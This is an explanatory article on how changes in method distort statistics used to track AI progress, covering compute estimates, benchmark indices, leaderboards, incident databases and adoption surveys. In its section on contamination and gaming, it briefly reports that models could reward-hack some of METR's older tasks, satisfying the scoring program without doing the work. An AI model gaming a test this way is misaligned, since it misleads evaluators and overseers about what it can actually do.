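# Methodology drift in the statistics used to track AI progress

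## The numbers used to follow AI progress

Researchers, governments and investors follow AI progress largely through published statistics: estimates of the computing power used for AI models, test scores, incident counts, and surveys of who uses the technology. The organizations that produce these statistics often change their methods. Such a change counts as methodology drift if it can alter the numbers without any change in the thing measured. It can also shift the trend in a chart, which readers can easily mistake for a change in AI itself.

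The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, traced the share of users from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 it was 17.3%. The share rose 5.4 percentage points in about twenty months, then 7.3 points within weeks. After that it was nearly flat, staying between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms may have rushed to adopt AI that autumn and then paused, but to judge whether they did, a reader has to know where each figure comes from, which differs a good deal from one kind of statistic to the next.

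### Four families of numbers

**Compute estimates.** Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains the main public series, a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950. One data point is the training compute of one model. Where the developer has published that number, Epoch simply enters it. Often the developer has not, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways round the gap. Staff can count the operations from the model's design, which for a language model comes to roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Or they can start from the hardware, multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed that real training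 runs reach, typically 30% to 50%. For iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, the developer had disclosed about 2,500 days of work on V100 chips, which gives:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the chip-days came from the developer. The peak speed depends on Epoch's guess about the number format, and the 0.3 is an assumption. When even fewer details are available, Epoch can estimate the compute from the model's benchmark scores, so one of these statistics is sometimes derived from another. Each entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval: a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The entry for GPT-4, which Epoch based only on secondhand reports, is labeled "speculative".

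**Benchmark scores and leaderboards.** A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and each data point is one model's score. Universities, companies and nonprofits publish benchmarks, and some organizations process the raw results further. For instance, the evaluator METR condenses results on more than a hundred software tasks into a 50% time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time.

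Single benchmarks wear out. Once the best models all score near the top, a test no longer separates them, a state that researchers call saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get past this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks:

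expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is therefore relative, and an ECI of 140 means an estimated capability halfway between those of the two models.

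A leaderboard can rank models without an answer key. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for one before the site reveals the models' names. Arena uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry, according to its *FAQ*. The method gives every model a strength s such that model A beats model B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B), and it picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. A model twice as strong as its rival should win two votes in three. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a public model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The result is a model's position relative to the others in the pool, as judged by the visitors who voted.

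Each data point in an incident database is an event that someone decided to include. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, names several of these databases, including the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), and a monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

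When someone submits a report, such as a news article, to the AI Incident Database, a human editor either attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. Ten articles about one crash should therefore make one incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The working test for "implicated" is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

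The OECD's monitor uses a news filter instead of an editor. It draws on a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The same page gives the number of incidents or hazards as around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another. Both databases can count only events that leave a public trace, and the OECD accepts that its monitor probably captures only a subset of all events.

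**Adoption surveys.** For the BTOS, someone at a firm fills in a questionnaire, and each data point is the percentage of firms that reported using AI in a given round. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, describes a sample of 1.2 million businesses, which the Census Bureau surveys in groups of 200,000, contacting each firm four or five times a year. One round in late 2025 received about 20,000 responses, roughly a tenth of a group, and 10% to 11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI.

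Other surveys give higher figures than the BTOS. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which samples individuals, about 41% of the labour force reported using generative AI at work in November 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls executives and weights their answers by employment, estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The BTOS figure at about the same time was 18% of firms. Allen thinks the largest part of the spread comes from what each survey samples and counts, since large firms use AI more and employ most people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights the BTOS answers by employment, and this raises the figure only to 32%. Allen's other explanations, such as how much use a respondent thinks worth reporting and the pressure on executives to look modern,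 may have to account for more of the gap.

### Who relies on the numbers

Allen's note is an example of reliance on these numbers. The Federal Reserve published it because the pace of adoption matters for productivity, employment and the soundness of investment in AI. The UK government and the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University, both cite Epoch's research. Forecasters also extrapolate from the trends. One post, *METR Time Horizons*, takes the recent growth rate of METR's series as a sign that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work, may be a median of three years away.

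Regulators have written one of these quantities, training compute, into law. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. A guide from the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says the Californian total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run. Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its headline figure for a model may differ from the total used under California's law.

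Developers can check their own records to see whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but outsiders have only estimates. If Epoch put a model at 10^25 FLOP with the label "speculative", the 90% interval would run from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, and the model might fall well below the European threshold or above the Californian one. Epoch nonetheless tracks how many models exceed 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, partly because of such laws. The count above the European threshold matters for policy now. The Commission can change that threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), writing in April for the news service MLex, called it outdated and expected tens of models to pass it within months.

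### Growth rates, doubling times and the logarithmic scale

Most of these users want a rate of growth more than any single value. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. The conversion to yearly growth is:

yearly growth factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

METR (2026) fitted a doubling time of 196 days to its time horizons for the whole period since 2019, and one of 131 days to models released since 2023. A doubling time of 196 days gives 365 / 196 = 1.86 doublings a year, or growth of about 3.6 times (2^1.86). A doubling time of 131 days gives 2.79 doublings a year, or growth of about 6.9 times. Shortening the doubling time by a third therefore almost doubles the yearly growth factor. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the starting value by 48 and the faster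 rate by nearly 330.

Even rounding affects the growth estimate. METR describes a doubling time of 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half, and *METR Time Horizons* converts the seven months into growth of about 3.3 times a year. Over three years, that is growth by a factor of 35, compared with 48 using the unrounded figure.

On an ordinary axis, exponential growth looks almost flat and then rises steeply. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate, and any change in the rate appears as a kink. The scale also makes it easy to convert ratios into time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At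 that pace, the tenfold step from the European threshold to the Californian one takes about 17 months (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years). The factor of 31 that goes with a "speculative" label corresponds to a little over two years of growth in either direction.

Adoption rates need different handling because a share of firms cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. When the starting share is small, a gain of a few percentage points is also a large percentage increase. Allen reports that the BTOS rate rose by 68% over the year to September 2025, which was a gain of 3.9 percentage points.

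Published growth rates usually come with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that if researchers repeated the measurement many times, a stated share of the ranges (often 90% or 95%) would contain the true value. The interval accounts for chance in which firms, tasks or votes were sampled, but generally not for changes in method. Epoch estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, with an interval of four to six times. METR's interval for its 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, equivalent to growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year.

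## What methodology drift is and how it differs from real change

A change of method counts as methodology drift if it can alter a series while the thing measured stays the same. A series is one organization's measurements of one quantity over time. A new method that gives the same numbers as the old one still counts as drift, because nobody knows that the numbers agree until someone compares them.

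Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, traces the autumn 2025 jump in the Census Bureau's figures for AI use to a change in the bureau's question. The bureau used to ask about AI use "in the production of goods and services", but in November it began asking about use "in any business function".

### Five kinds of drift

- **Revision** is a new value for a past point, with the definition unchanged. Statistical offices often publish a figure three times, as Eurostat's *ESS Handbook for Quality Reports* describes, and each version replaces the last.
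- **Redefinition** is a change in what the makers say the series measures, such as the Census Bureau's new question.
- **Replacement of the test items or the scoring rule** is common in AI evaluation. In January 2026 METR moved its time horizons from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228.
- **Change of coverage** alters the share of real cases that a survey or database finds and admits. When a statistical office obtains a more complete list of firms, its estimate of investment suddenly rises, as *Data-related issues with composite indicators* (2015) points out.
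- **Discontinuation** is the end of a series, or of the means to extend it. METR could not run some older models on its new tasks because they were no longer publicly available.

The end of a series alters no numbers by itself. Trouble starts when a reader continues the line with figures from somewhere else.

A single reform can involve several kinds of drift. In 2005 Statistics Netherlands introduced a new crime survey to replace an older telephone survey on policing. It rewrote the questionnaire and added people without a listed landline, whom the telephone survey had left out. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008), in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, point out that comparing the two surveys gives only the net effect of everything that changed.

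Not every change in method creates a break in series, the date at which values before and after stop being directly comparable, so someone has to judge which ones do. In 2005 the officials who run the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, changed the mathematics test. For 12th-graders, the share of algebra rose from 25% to 35%, and the share of number properties and operations fell from 20% to 10%. The officials judged this enough to end the old trend line and start a new one, according to the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017). For younger pupils, they judged the changes minimal and continued a trend line that began in 1990.

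When a change in method has a noticeable effect that is too small to call a break, Eurostat's handbook allows a statistical office to phase in the new values, keeping each step below the sampling error. No reader will then mistake a single step for a real movement, but the steps still add up over the phase-in.

### Separating drift from real change

Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, treat a published estimate as the sum of the true value, the bias of the method and the sampling error. Bias is error that pushes consistently in one direction, for instance because certain people never answer the phone. Subtracting an earlier estimate from a later one gives:

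observed change = real change + change in the measure + noise

The change in the measure is the new method's bias minus the old method's. It can be large. When Finland switched its labour force survey from postal forms to personal interviews in 1983, the estimated number of employed people rose by 100,000, according to Eurostat's handbook. (For quantities that grow exponentially, the same sum applies to the logarithms.)

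Sampling noise cannot explain the jump in the Census Bureau's figures. Each round has about 20,000 responses. Under simple random sampling, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rounds would be about 0.7 percentage points, and the observed change was 7.3 points. The survey's weighting widens the margin, but is very unlikely to make it ten times larger.

That leaves 7.3 = real change + change in the measure, which is one equation with two unknowns. The real change could be zero, a rise of 7.3 points, or even a fall of 2 points if the new wording added 9.3. Most readers will think the rewording is the more likely cause because adoption moved slowly before and after it, but that conclusion relies on an assumption about how firms behave. A flat line can also mislead, because a redesign can cancel out a real change in the opposite direction, as van den Brakel and colleagues noted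 in 2008.

The makers of a statistic can separate methodology drift from real change with an overlap, a period or set of models for which they use both the old and the new method. Suppose the Census Bureau had put each wording to half of the firms in the same fortnight, and the old wording had given 10.5% and the new one 17.3%. The true rate is the same for both halves, so the difference of 6.8 points comes from the change in wording, give or take some noise. The real change is the 0.5-point rise in the old-wording figure since the last round.

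The new Dutch crime survey overlapped with only one of its two predecessors. In early 2005 Statistics Netherlands compared about 5,500 respondents to the new survey with 52,500 in the policing survey, and found that the new design shifted reported satisfaction with the police by about 10%. That was one reason the Ministry of the Interior kept the policing survey going in 2006. The other predecessor, a face-to-face survey of crime victims, had closed at the end of 2004 for lack of money. The new survey then recorded a sharp rise in offences, while the ministry had a tough policy to reduce crime. Because these two surveys had not overlapped, the statisticians had to forecast what the closed survey would have found.

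Any such forecast depends on assumptions about the real trend. The UK's Office for National Statistics moved its border survey of travellers from paper to tablets in 2017 and 2018, also without running both methods side by side. Its model assumed that the real trend changes smoothly, and attributed any shift that followed the site-by-site roll-out to the tablets. *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection* (Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield, 2024) warns that the effect of an unexpected event such as Brexit could get mixed into the estimate of the tablets' effect.

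AI evaluators can separate methodology drift from real change more easily than survey statisticians can, because they can retest a stored model that hasn't changed, unlike the firms and travellers in a survey. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes on its old tasks and 214 minutes on its new ones. Part of that 55% rise may be noise, but none of it can be progress, because the model was the same.

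### Noise, constant bias, saturation, contamination and gaming

Sampling noise has no consistent direction and shrinks as the sample grows. Four times as many responses would halve the Census Bureau's margin of error, but would not change the effect of the new question.

A constant bias makes a statistic's level wrong but doesn't affect its trend. If Epoch assumed that every training run reached 30% of peak speed when the true figure was always 40%, all its estimates would be a quarter too low, but the growth rate would still be correct. Van den Brakel and colleagues (2017) note that such a bias can't be seen while the method stays the same. Improving the method reveals the bias and can therefore cause a break in the series.

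When a benchmark saturates, the test and the scoring rule stay the same. By Epoch's formula, a model that improves from 150 to 160 on the ECI gains 23 percentage points on the benchmark ARC-AGI, while one that improves from 170 to 180 gains about half a point. The two improvements are equally large on Epoch's scale, but in the second case the ARC-AGI score has almost no room left to rise.

Contamination means that test answers are in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. Gaming means raising a score in a way the test's makers did not intend. Some of METR's old tasks, for example, were easy to "reward-hack", meaning a model could satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Both resemble drift because they raise the score without improving the ability being measured, but they come from the model or its training, and the test itself has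 not changed.

Drift and contamination need different remedies. A careful record of test versions would expose drift, but it would show nothing wrong with a contaminated benchmark. To detect contamination, researchers need fresh questions, and adding those questions to the published benchmark causes some drift.

### Hard cases

When a test's makers add harder tasks because models have outgrown it, that is methodology drift, even if there is a good reason for the change. *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) compares this kind of updating to changes in the consumer price index. Statisticians dropped the rotary phone from the index's basket of goods and eventually added the mobile phone. The basket has changed completely over the decades, but the index is still useful because each basket was similar to the one before.

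A survey measure can drift even when the question's wording stays the same, because the words can change meaning. Goldschlag observes that respondents' understanding of "AI" can shift as the technology develops and spreads. For example, a firm might have used the same machine-learning software to forecast sales since 2020. When a survey asks in 2023 whether the firm uses AI, its manager counts the software and answers yes. By 2026 the manager takes "AI" to mean chatbots and answers no. The measured rate of AI use falls, although the firm has changed nothing.

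A change in how respondents read a question counts as drift because their reading is a step in producing the figure, as scoring is in a benchmark. A contaminated model, by contrast, is the thing being tested. This kind of drift is also unusually hard to detect. The 2017 model assumes that a given method's bias is constant over time, but here the bias changes without any reform to mark the date. Running the old and new questionnaires over the same period doesn't help either, because they are identical.

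A developer may also update a model without changing its name. METR's original estimates put two dated versions of GPT-4 at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, though the confidence intervals overlap so much that the gap may be noise. If the gap is real, a series that tracks whatever product is sold as GPT-4 should count it as real change, since customers got a better model. But if an index uses GPT-4 as an anchor, an item whose score is held fixed to keep the scale stable, the same rise is drift, and it makes every other model look worse than it is.

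Correcting a coding error makes a series more accurate, but it is still drift, because the published values change when the thing they measure has not. If the makers recompute every past value, the corrected series has no break, though forecasts made from the old figures now have the wrong starting point. If they correct only new values, they create a break. Official statisticians would call such a correction a matter of accuracy. Eurostat's handbook puts mistakes and revisions under that heading and reserves "comparability" for differences in concepts and methods. "Methodology drift" as used here covers both kinds of change.

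### Whether drift is a fault

The case for keeping a measure unchanged draws heavily on an episode in American education. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that NAEP's 1985–86 results suggested a substantial fall in reading performance among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Education Week (1988) reported that changes in the test's design were blamed, and quoted a critic who complained that an assessment does little good if people respond to every surprising result by looking for other explanations. Albert Beaton later coined the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure", which the National Academies describe as a guiding rule for NAEP.

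A measure frozen under this rule becomes outdated. AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a "fundamental tension" between keeping NAEP current with what schools teach and keeping it the same in order to measure change. The problem is worse in AI, where a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly useless within a couple of years. METR made a similar argument when it called its new tasks an improvement "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". It also acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A stricter selection rule might have let METR update its tasks with less drift.

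Eurostat's *Definition of quality in statistics* (2003) defines relevance as the degree to which statistics meet users' needs, and comparability over time as the extent to which differences between figures at different dates come from differences in the true values. It lists the two as a trade-off, as it does timeliness and accuracy. If that is right, changing a measure is a fault only when it is done without notice, or without a period of overlap between the old and new measures when one was practical.

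NAEP's managers kept one set of tests essentially frozen, with results going back to the early 1970s, and updated another as teaching changed. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, says the two trend lines do not quite match in the years both sets cover. Both trend lines may still be accurate, because the two sets of tests measure somewhat different things.

Ho would give up strict comparability with a distant starting year and ask only that scores keep their meaning within any "moving window" of four to eight years. He cites the Ship of Theseus, whose keepers replaced each plank as it decayed. Whether or not it is still the original ship, it closely resembles the ship of a few years ago. That standard is sensible for schools but less useful to people who forecast AI. METR changed its tasks less than a year after first publishing its time horizons, and forecasters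 who use the whole trend line since 2019 are comparing models at opposite ends of it.

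## Revised estimates: training compute and computing capacity

Although outsiders can retest a stored model, they cannot rerun its training to measure the compute used, so many of the training-compute figures in Epoch AI's database are estimates. Epoch may revise them when a developer discloses more information, when its staff find a better method, or when the rules about what to count change.

### Two estimates for one model

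Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good test case because Meta disclosed enough to estimate its training compute both from its design and from its hardware. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Counting the operations gives:

6 × 70 × 10^9 parameters × 15 × 10^12 tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

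The 6 is made up of two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Meta's model card, a fact sheet published with the model, also reports 6.4 million hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the total is:

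6.4 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware estimate falls to 6.8 × 10^24 operations at 30% utilization and rises to 1.1 × 10^25 at 50%, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. It matches the operation count only at 28% utilization, slightly below the 30% to 50% that Epoch considers typical. The chips may have lost time to failures and restarts. The factor of 6 in the operation count also leaves out some of the computation a model does to relate distant words to each other.

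Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually require guessing utilization. If Meta had disclosed only the chip-hours at first and the number of tokens a year later, switching methods would have cut the estimate from 9.1 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or by 31%. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so that cut equals nearly three months of growth.

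The factor of 6 is a shortcut that is less accurate for small models. For the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, Epoch added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the shortcut to the model's 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens gives 9.5 × 10^18, over a third more. Nearly 30% of the parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and the shortcut counts them even though looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. In a model as large as Llama 3 70B, these tables hold only a few percent of the parameters.

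### Why estimates change

Unreported details can greatly change an estimate of training compute. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100 chip, but the number format was not reported. According to Epoch AI, the format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few of them for each token, so Epoch counts only the parameters active for each token when it estimates training compute. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. An outsider can easily make this mistake if a developer keeps a model's design secret, and a later disclosure would then cause a very large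 revision.

For closed models, the evidence is often indirect. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second and utilization of 30% to 50%, this implies 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The range is fairly narrow, but it assumes the leaked data is accurate.

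GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high figures gives 16.5 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty in chip-days is somewhat smaller. Converting chip-days to operations also requires an assumption about utilization. Epoch estimated the cost of the run from the cluster and the dates because it had better evidence for those than for the number of operations.

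Estimates of training compute sometimes rest mainly on a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10^25, close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, relies on comparisons with other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Epoch also had only an estimate. If Epoch learned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken far more compute than estimated, it would probably have to raise the figure for Opus 4 too.

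Epoch AI estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Newer models tend to achieve more with the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate their compute. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only models that were about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient. A different comparison group would have changed the estimates even if developers had disclosed nothing new.

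Estimates of training compute also depend on which stages count as training. Post-training is further training, for instance by reinforcement learning, of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. If a developer moved most of its computing into post-training and Epoch entered all the post-training compute in the separate column for fine-tuning, the main column would show little growth while the total rose.

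Estimates of training compute leave out experiments, and including them can reverse the trend from one model to the next. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

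### Epoch's change record

Epoch AI's change record for the database's documentation shows that it redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals in June 2024. This changed what the labels meant, but not the estimates. Each label now describes the least certain of training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a low-confidence label because the amount of training data is uncertain, and an analyst who keeps only "confident" entries will exclude it.

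The second entry, from May 2025, covers a clarified criterion for "frontier" models and a new formula for the power a training run draws. The formula now allows for the less efficient data centers of earlier decades. It adds 23% for cooling and similar overhead for models before 2009, falling to 8% in 2025, so this adjustment can change an estimate by at most 14%.

The definition of a frontier model could matter more. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Another version of the page set the cutoff at the top five. The stricter cutoff raises the group's average compute, but it doesn't change the growth rate if the top five and the top ten grow at the same pace. A model's frontier status can also change when Epoch AI revises its data on other models. If staff add a large model from 2022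 that they had missed, the model that ranked tenth at the time drops to eleventh and is no longer a frontier model.

In July 2025 Epoch extended its documentation from notable models to every model it records, so comparing the size of the database over time can be misleading. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) drew on 796 notable models, and in September 2025 Epoch advertised a database of more than 3,000 models. Most of that apparent fourfold growth may come from counting models that are not notable.

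None of the three entries gives both an old and a new value for any model. The database includes notes on how staff reached each estimate, but a reader would need dated copies of the data to find out whether the figure for GPT-4 has changed.

### How many notable models?

Epoch calls a model notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as advancing the state of the art, gathering more than 1,000 citations or having over a million monthly users. The Stanford AI Index takes its yearly counts of notable models from Epoch's database. Its 2023 edition counted 16 from American institutions in 2022, its 2024 edition counted 61 in 2023, and its 2025 edition counted 40 in 2024. A reader who treated these counts as a series would conclude that American output nearly quadrupled and then fell by a third.

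Counts of notable models from different editions of the AI Index should not be read as a series. Epoch keeps adding both new and old models to its data, and the AI Index's editors warn that counts for a given year may not match those in the previous edition. The total for a single year also depends on who is counting and how. The AI Index's 2024 edition reported 87 notable models for 2023, with 51 from industry, 15 from universities and 21 from collaborations between the two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 70 for the same year. The lower figure covers only base models, each with its own full training run. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so Epoch counted the two as one. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that Epoch removed any models. Training compute was known for only 44 of the 70.

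The criteria also guarantee revisions. A paper can take years to gather 1,000 citations, so some models released in 2024 will become notable only later, and the count for the latest year in any edition will tend to be too low. Epoch had to decide how to treat this lag when it projected the number of models to 2030, because its yearly count of notable models with known compute had fallen slightly since 2021. For its main projection, Epoch used the whole record since 2010 without adjustment, which gave growth of 18% a year and 162 new models in 2030. For a more aggressive projection, it attributed the fall entirely to reporting lag and continued the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021, which gave 310. Much of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from a judgment about how complete the recent data were.

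The database's coverage may also be changing. The number of notable base models had grown by 12% a year since 2010, while the number with known compute had grown by 18%. If both trends continued, there would be 155 notable base models in 2030, 140 of them with known compute. By about 2032, the number with known compute would exceed the total, which is impossible. At least one of the trends must therefore change before then, even if AI developers change nothing about how they work.

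### The growth rate since 2018

The best-known early figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) assembled the dataset that became Epoch AI's database and, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found much slower growth. Epoch has since published several updates, including *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

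| Source | Models covered | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Notable models | 2010–2022 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI (September 2025) | Notable models | since 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI (undated) | Frontier models | since 2020 | 4.8× | 5.3 months |
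| Epoch AI (November 2026) | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Most of the drop from 11.5 to 4 probably reflects the choice of models and dates rather than a slowdown. OpenAI's chart ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system that used an exceptional amount of compute. Compute increased about 300,000-fold between them, or 18.2 doublings in roughly 61 months, so these two models alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, the same calculation would have given a doubling time of 4.1 months, and growth of 7.6 times a year instead of 11.5.

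The choice of models seems to matter less in recent data. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies, and all four showed recent growth of four to five times a year. The interval around its current figure, four to six times a year, includes every Epoch estimate in the table.

The rise from about 4 to 4.4 is the cleanest comparison, because both figures describe notable models since 2010. The newer figure adds later models and any changes to older entries. If growth was exactly 4 times a year until early 2022, it would have had to average about 6 times a year after that to bring the overall rate up to 4.4 by September 2025. That is faster than Epoch's own estimates for the years since 2020, so additions and corrections to the older data may have contributed. Rounding could also explain the difference.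 If "about 4" stood for 4.2, growth of 5.1 times a year after early 2022 would be enough. Settling the question would require refitting the 2010–2022 trend using today's database.

The current 5× figure for annual growth in training compute describes a narrower group of models over a shorter period than the 4× figure from 2022. Growth may have sped up a little, but comparing the two figures isn't enough to show it. The choice of estimate also affects projections. Over five years, growth of 4.4 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,650, and growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by 3,125.

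### When the unit changes

Epoch AI's FLOP counts treat an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although 8-bit numbers are much less precise. Chips can do low-precision operations faster, and developers have increasingly used them. Epoch AI credits lower-precision formats with an eightfold improvement in the energy efficiency of training over ten years, or about 23% a year. Some of the growth in FLOP therefore comes from switching to faster, less precise operations. That may be a real gain if the models are just as good, but it means that FLOP totals from different years count different mixes of operations.

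Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Even with this unit fixed, the published growth rates differ. Epoch AI has estimated that total available capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6 times in 2023. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers all the chips in existence over a period that includes the surge, while the second covers only new chips since then.

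In November 2026 Epoch introduced a different unit for inference (running a finished model), the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does. Doubling their peak speed therefore helps little if the memory is no faster. Large models are also spread over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

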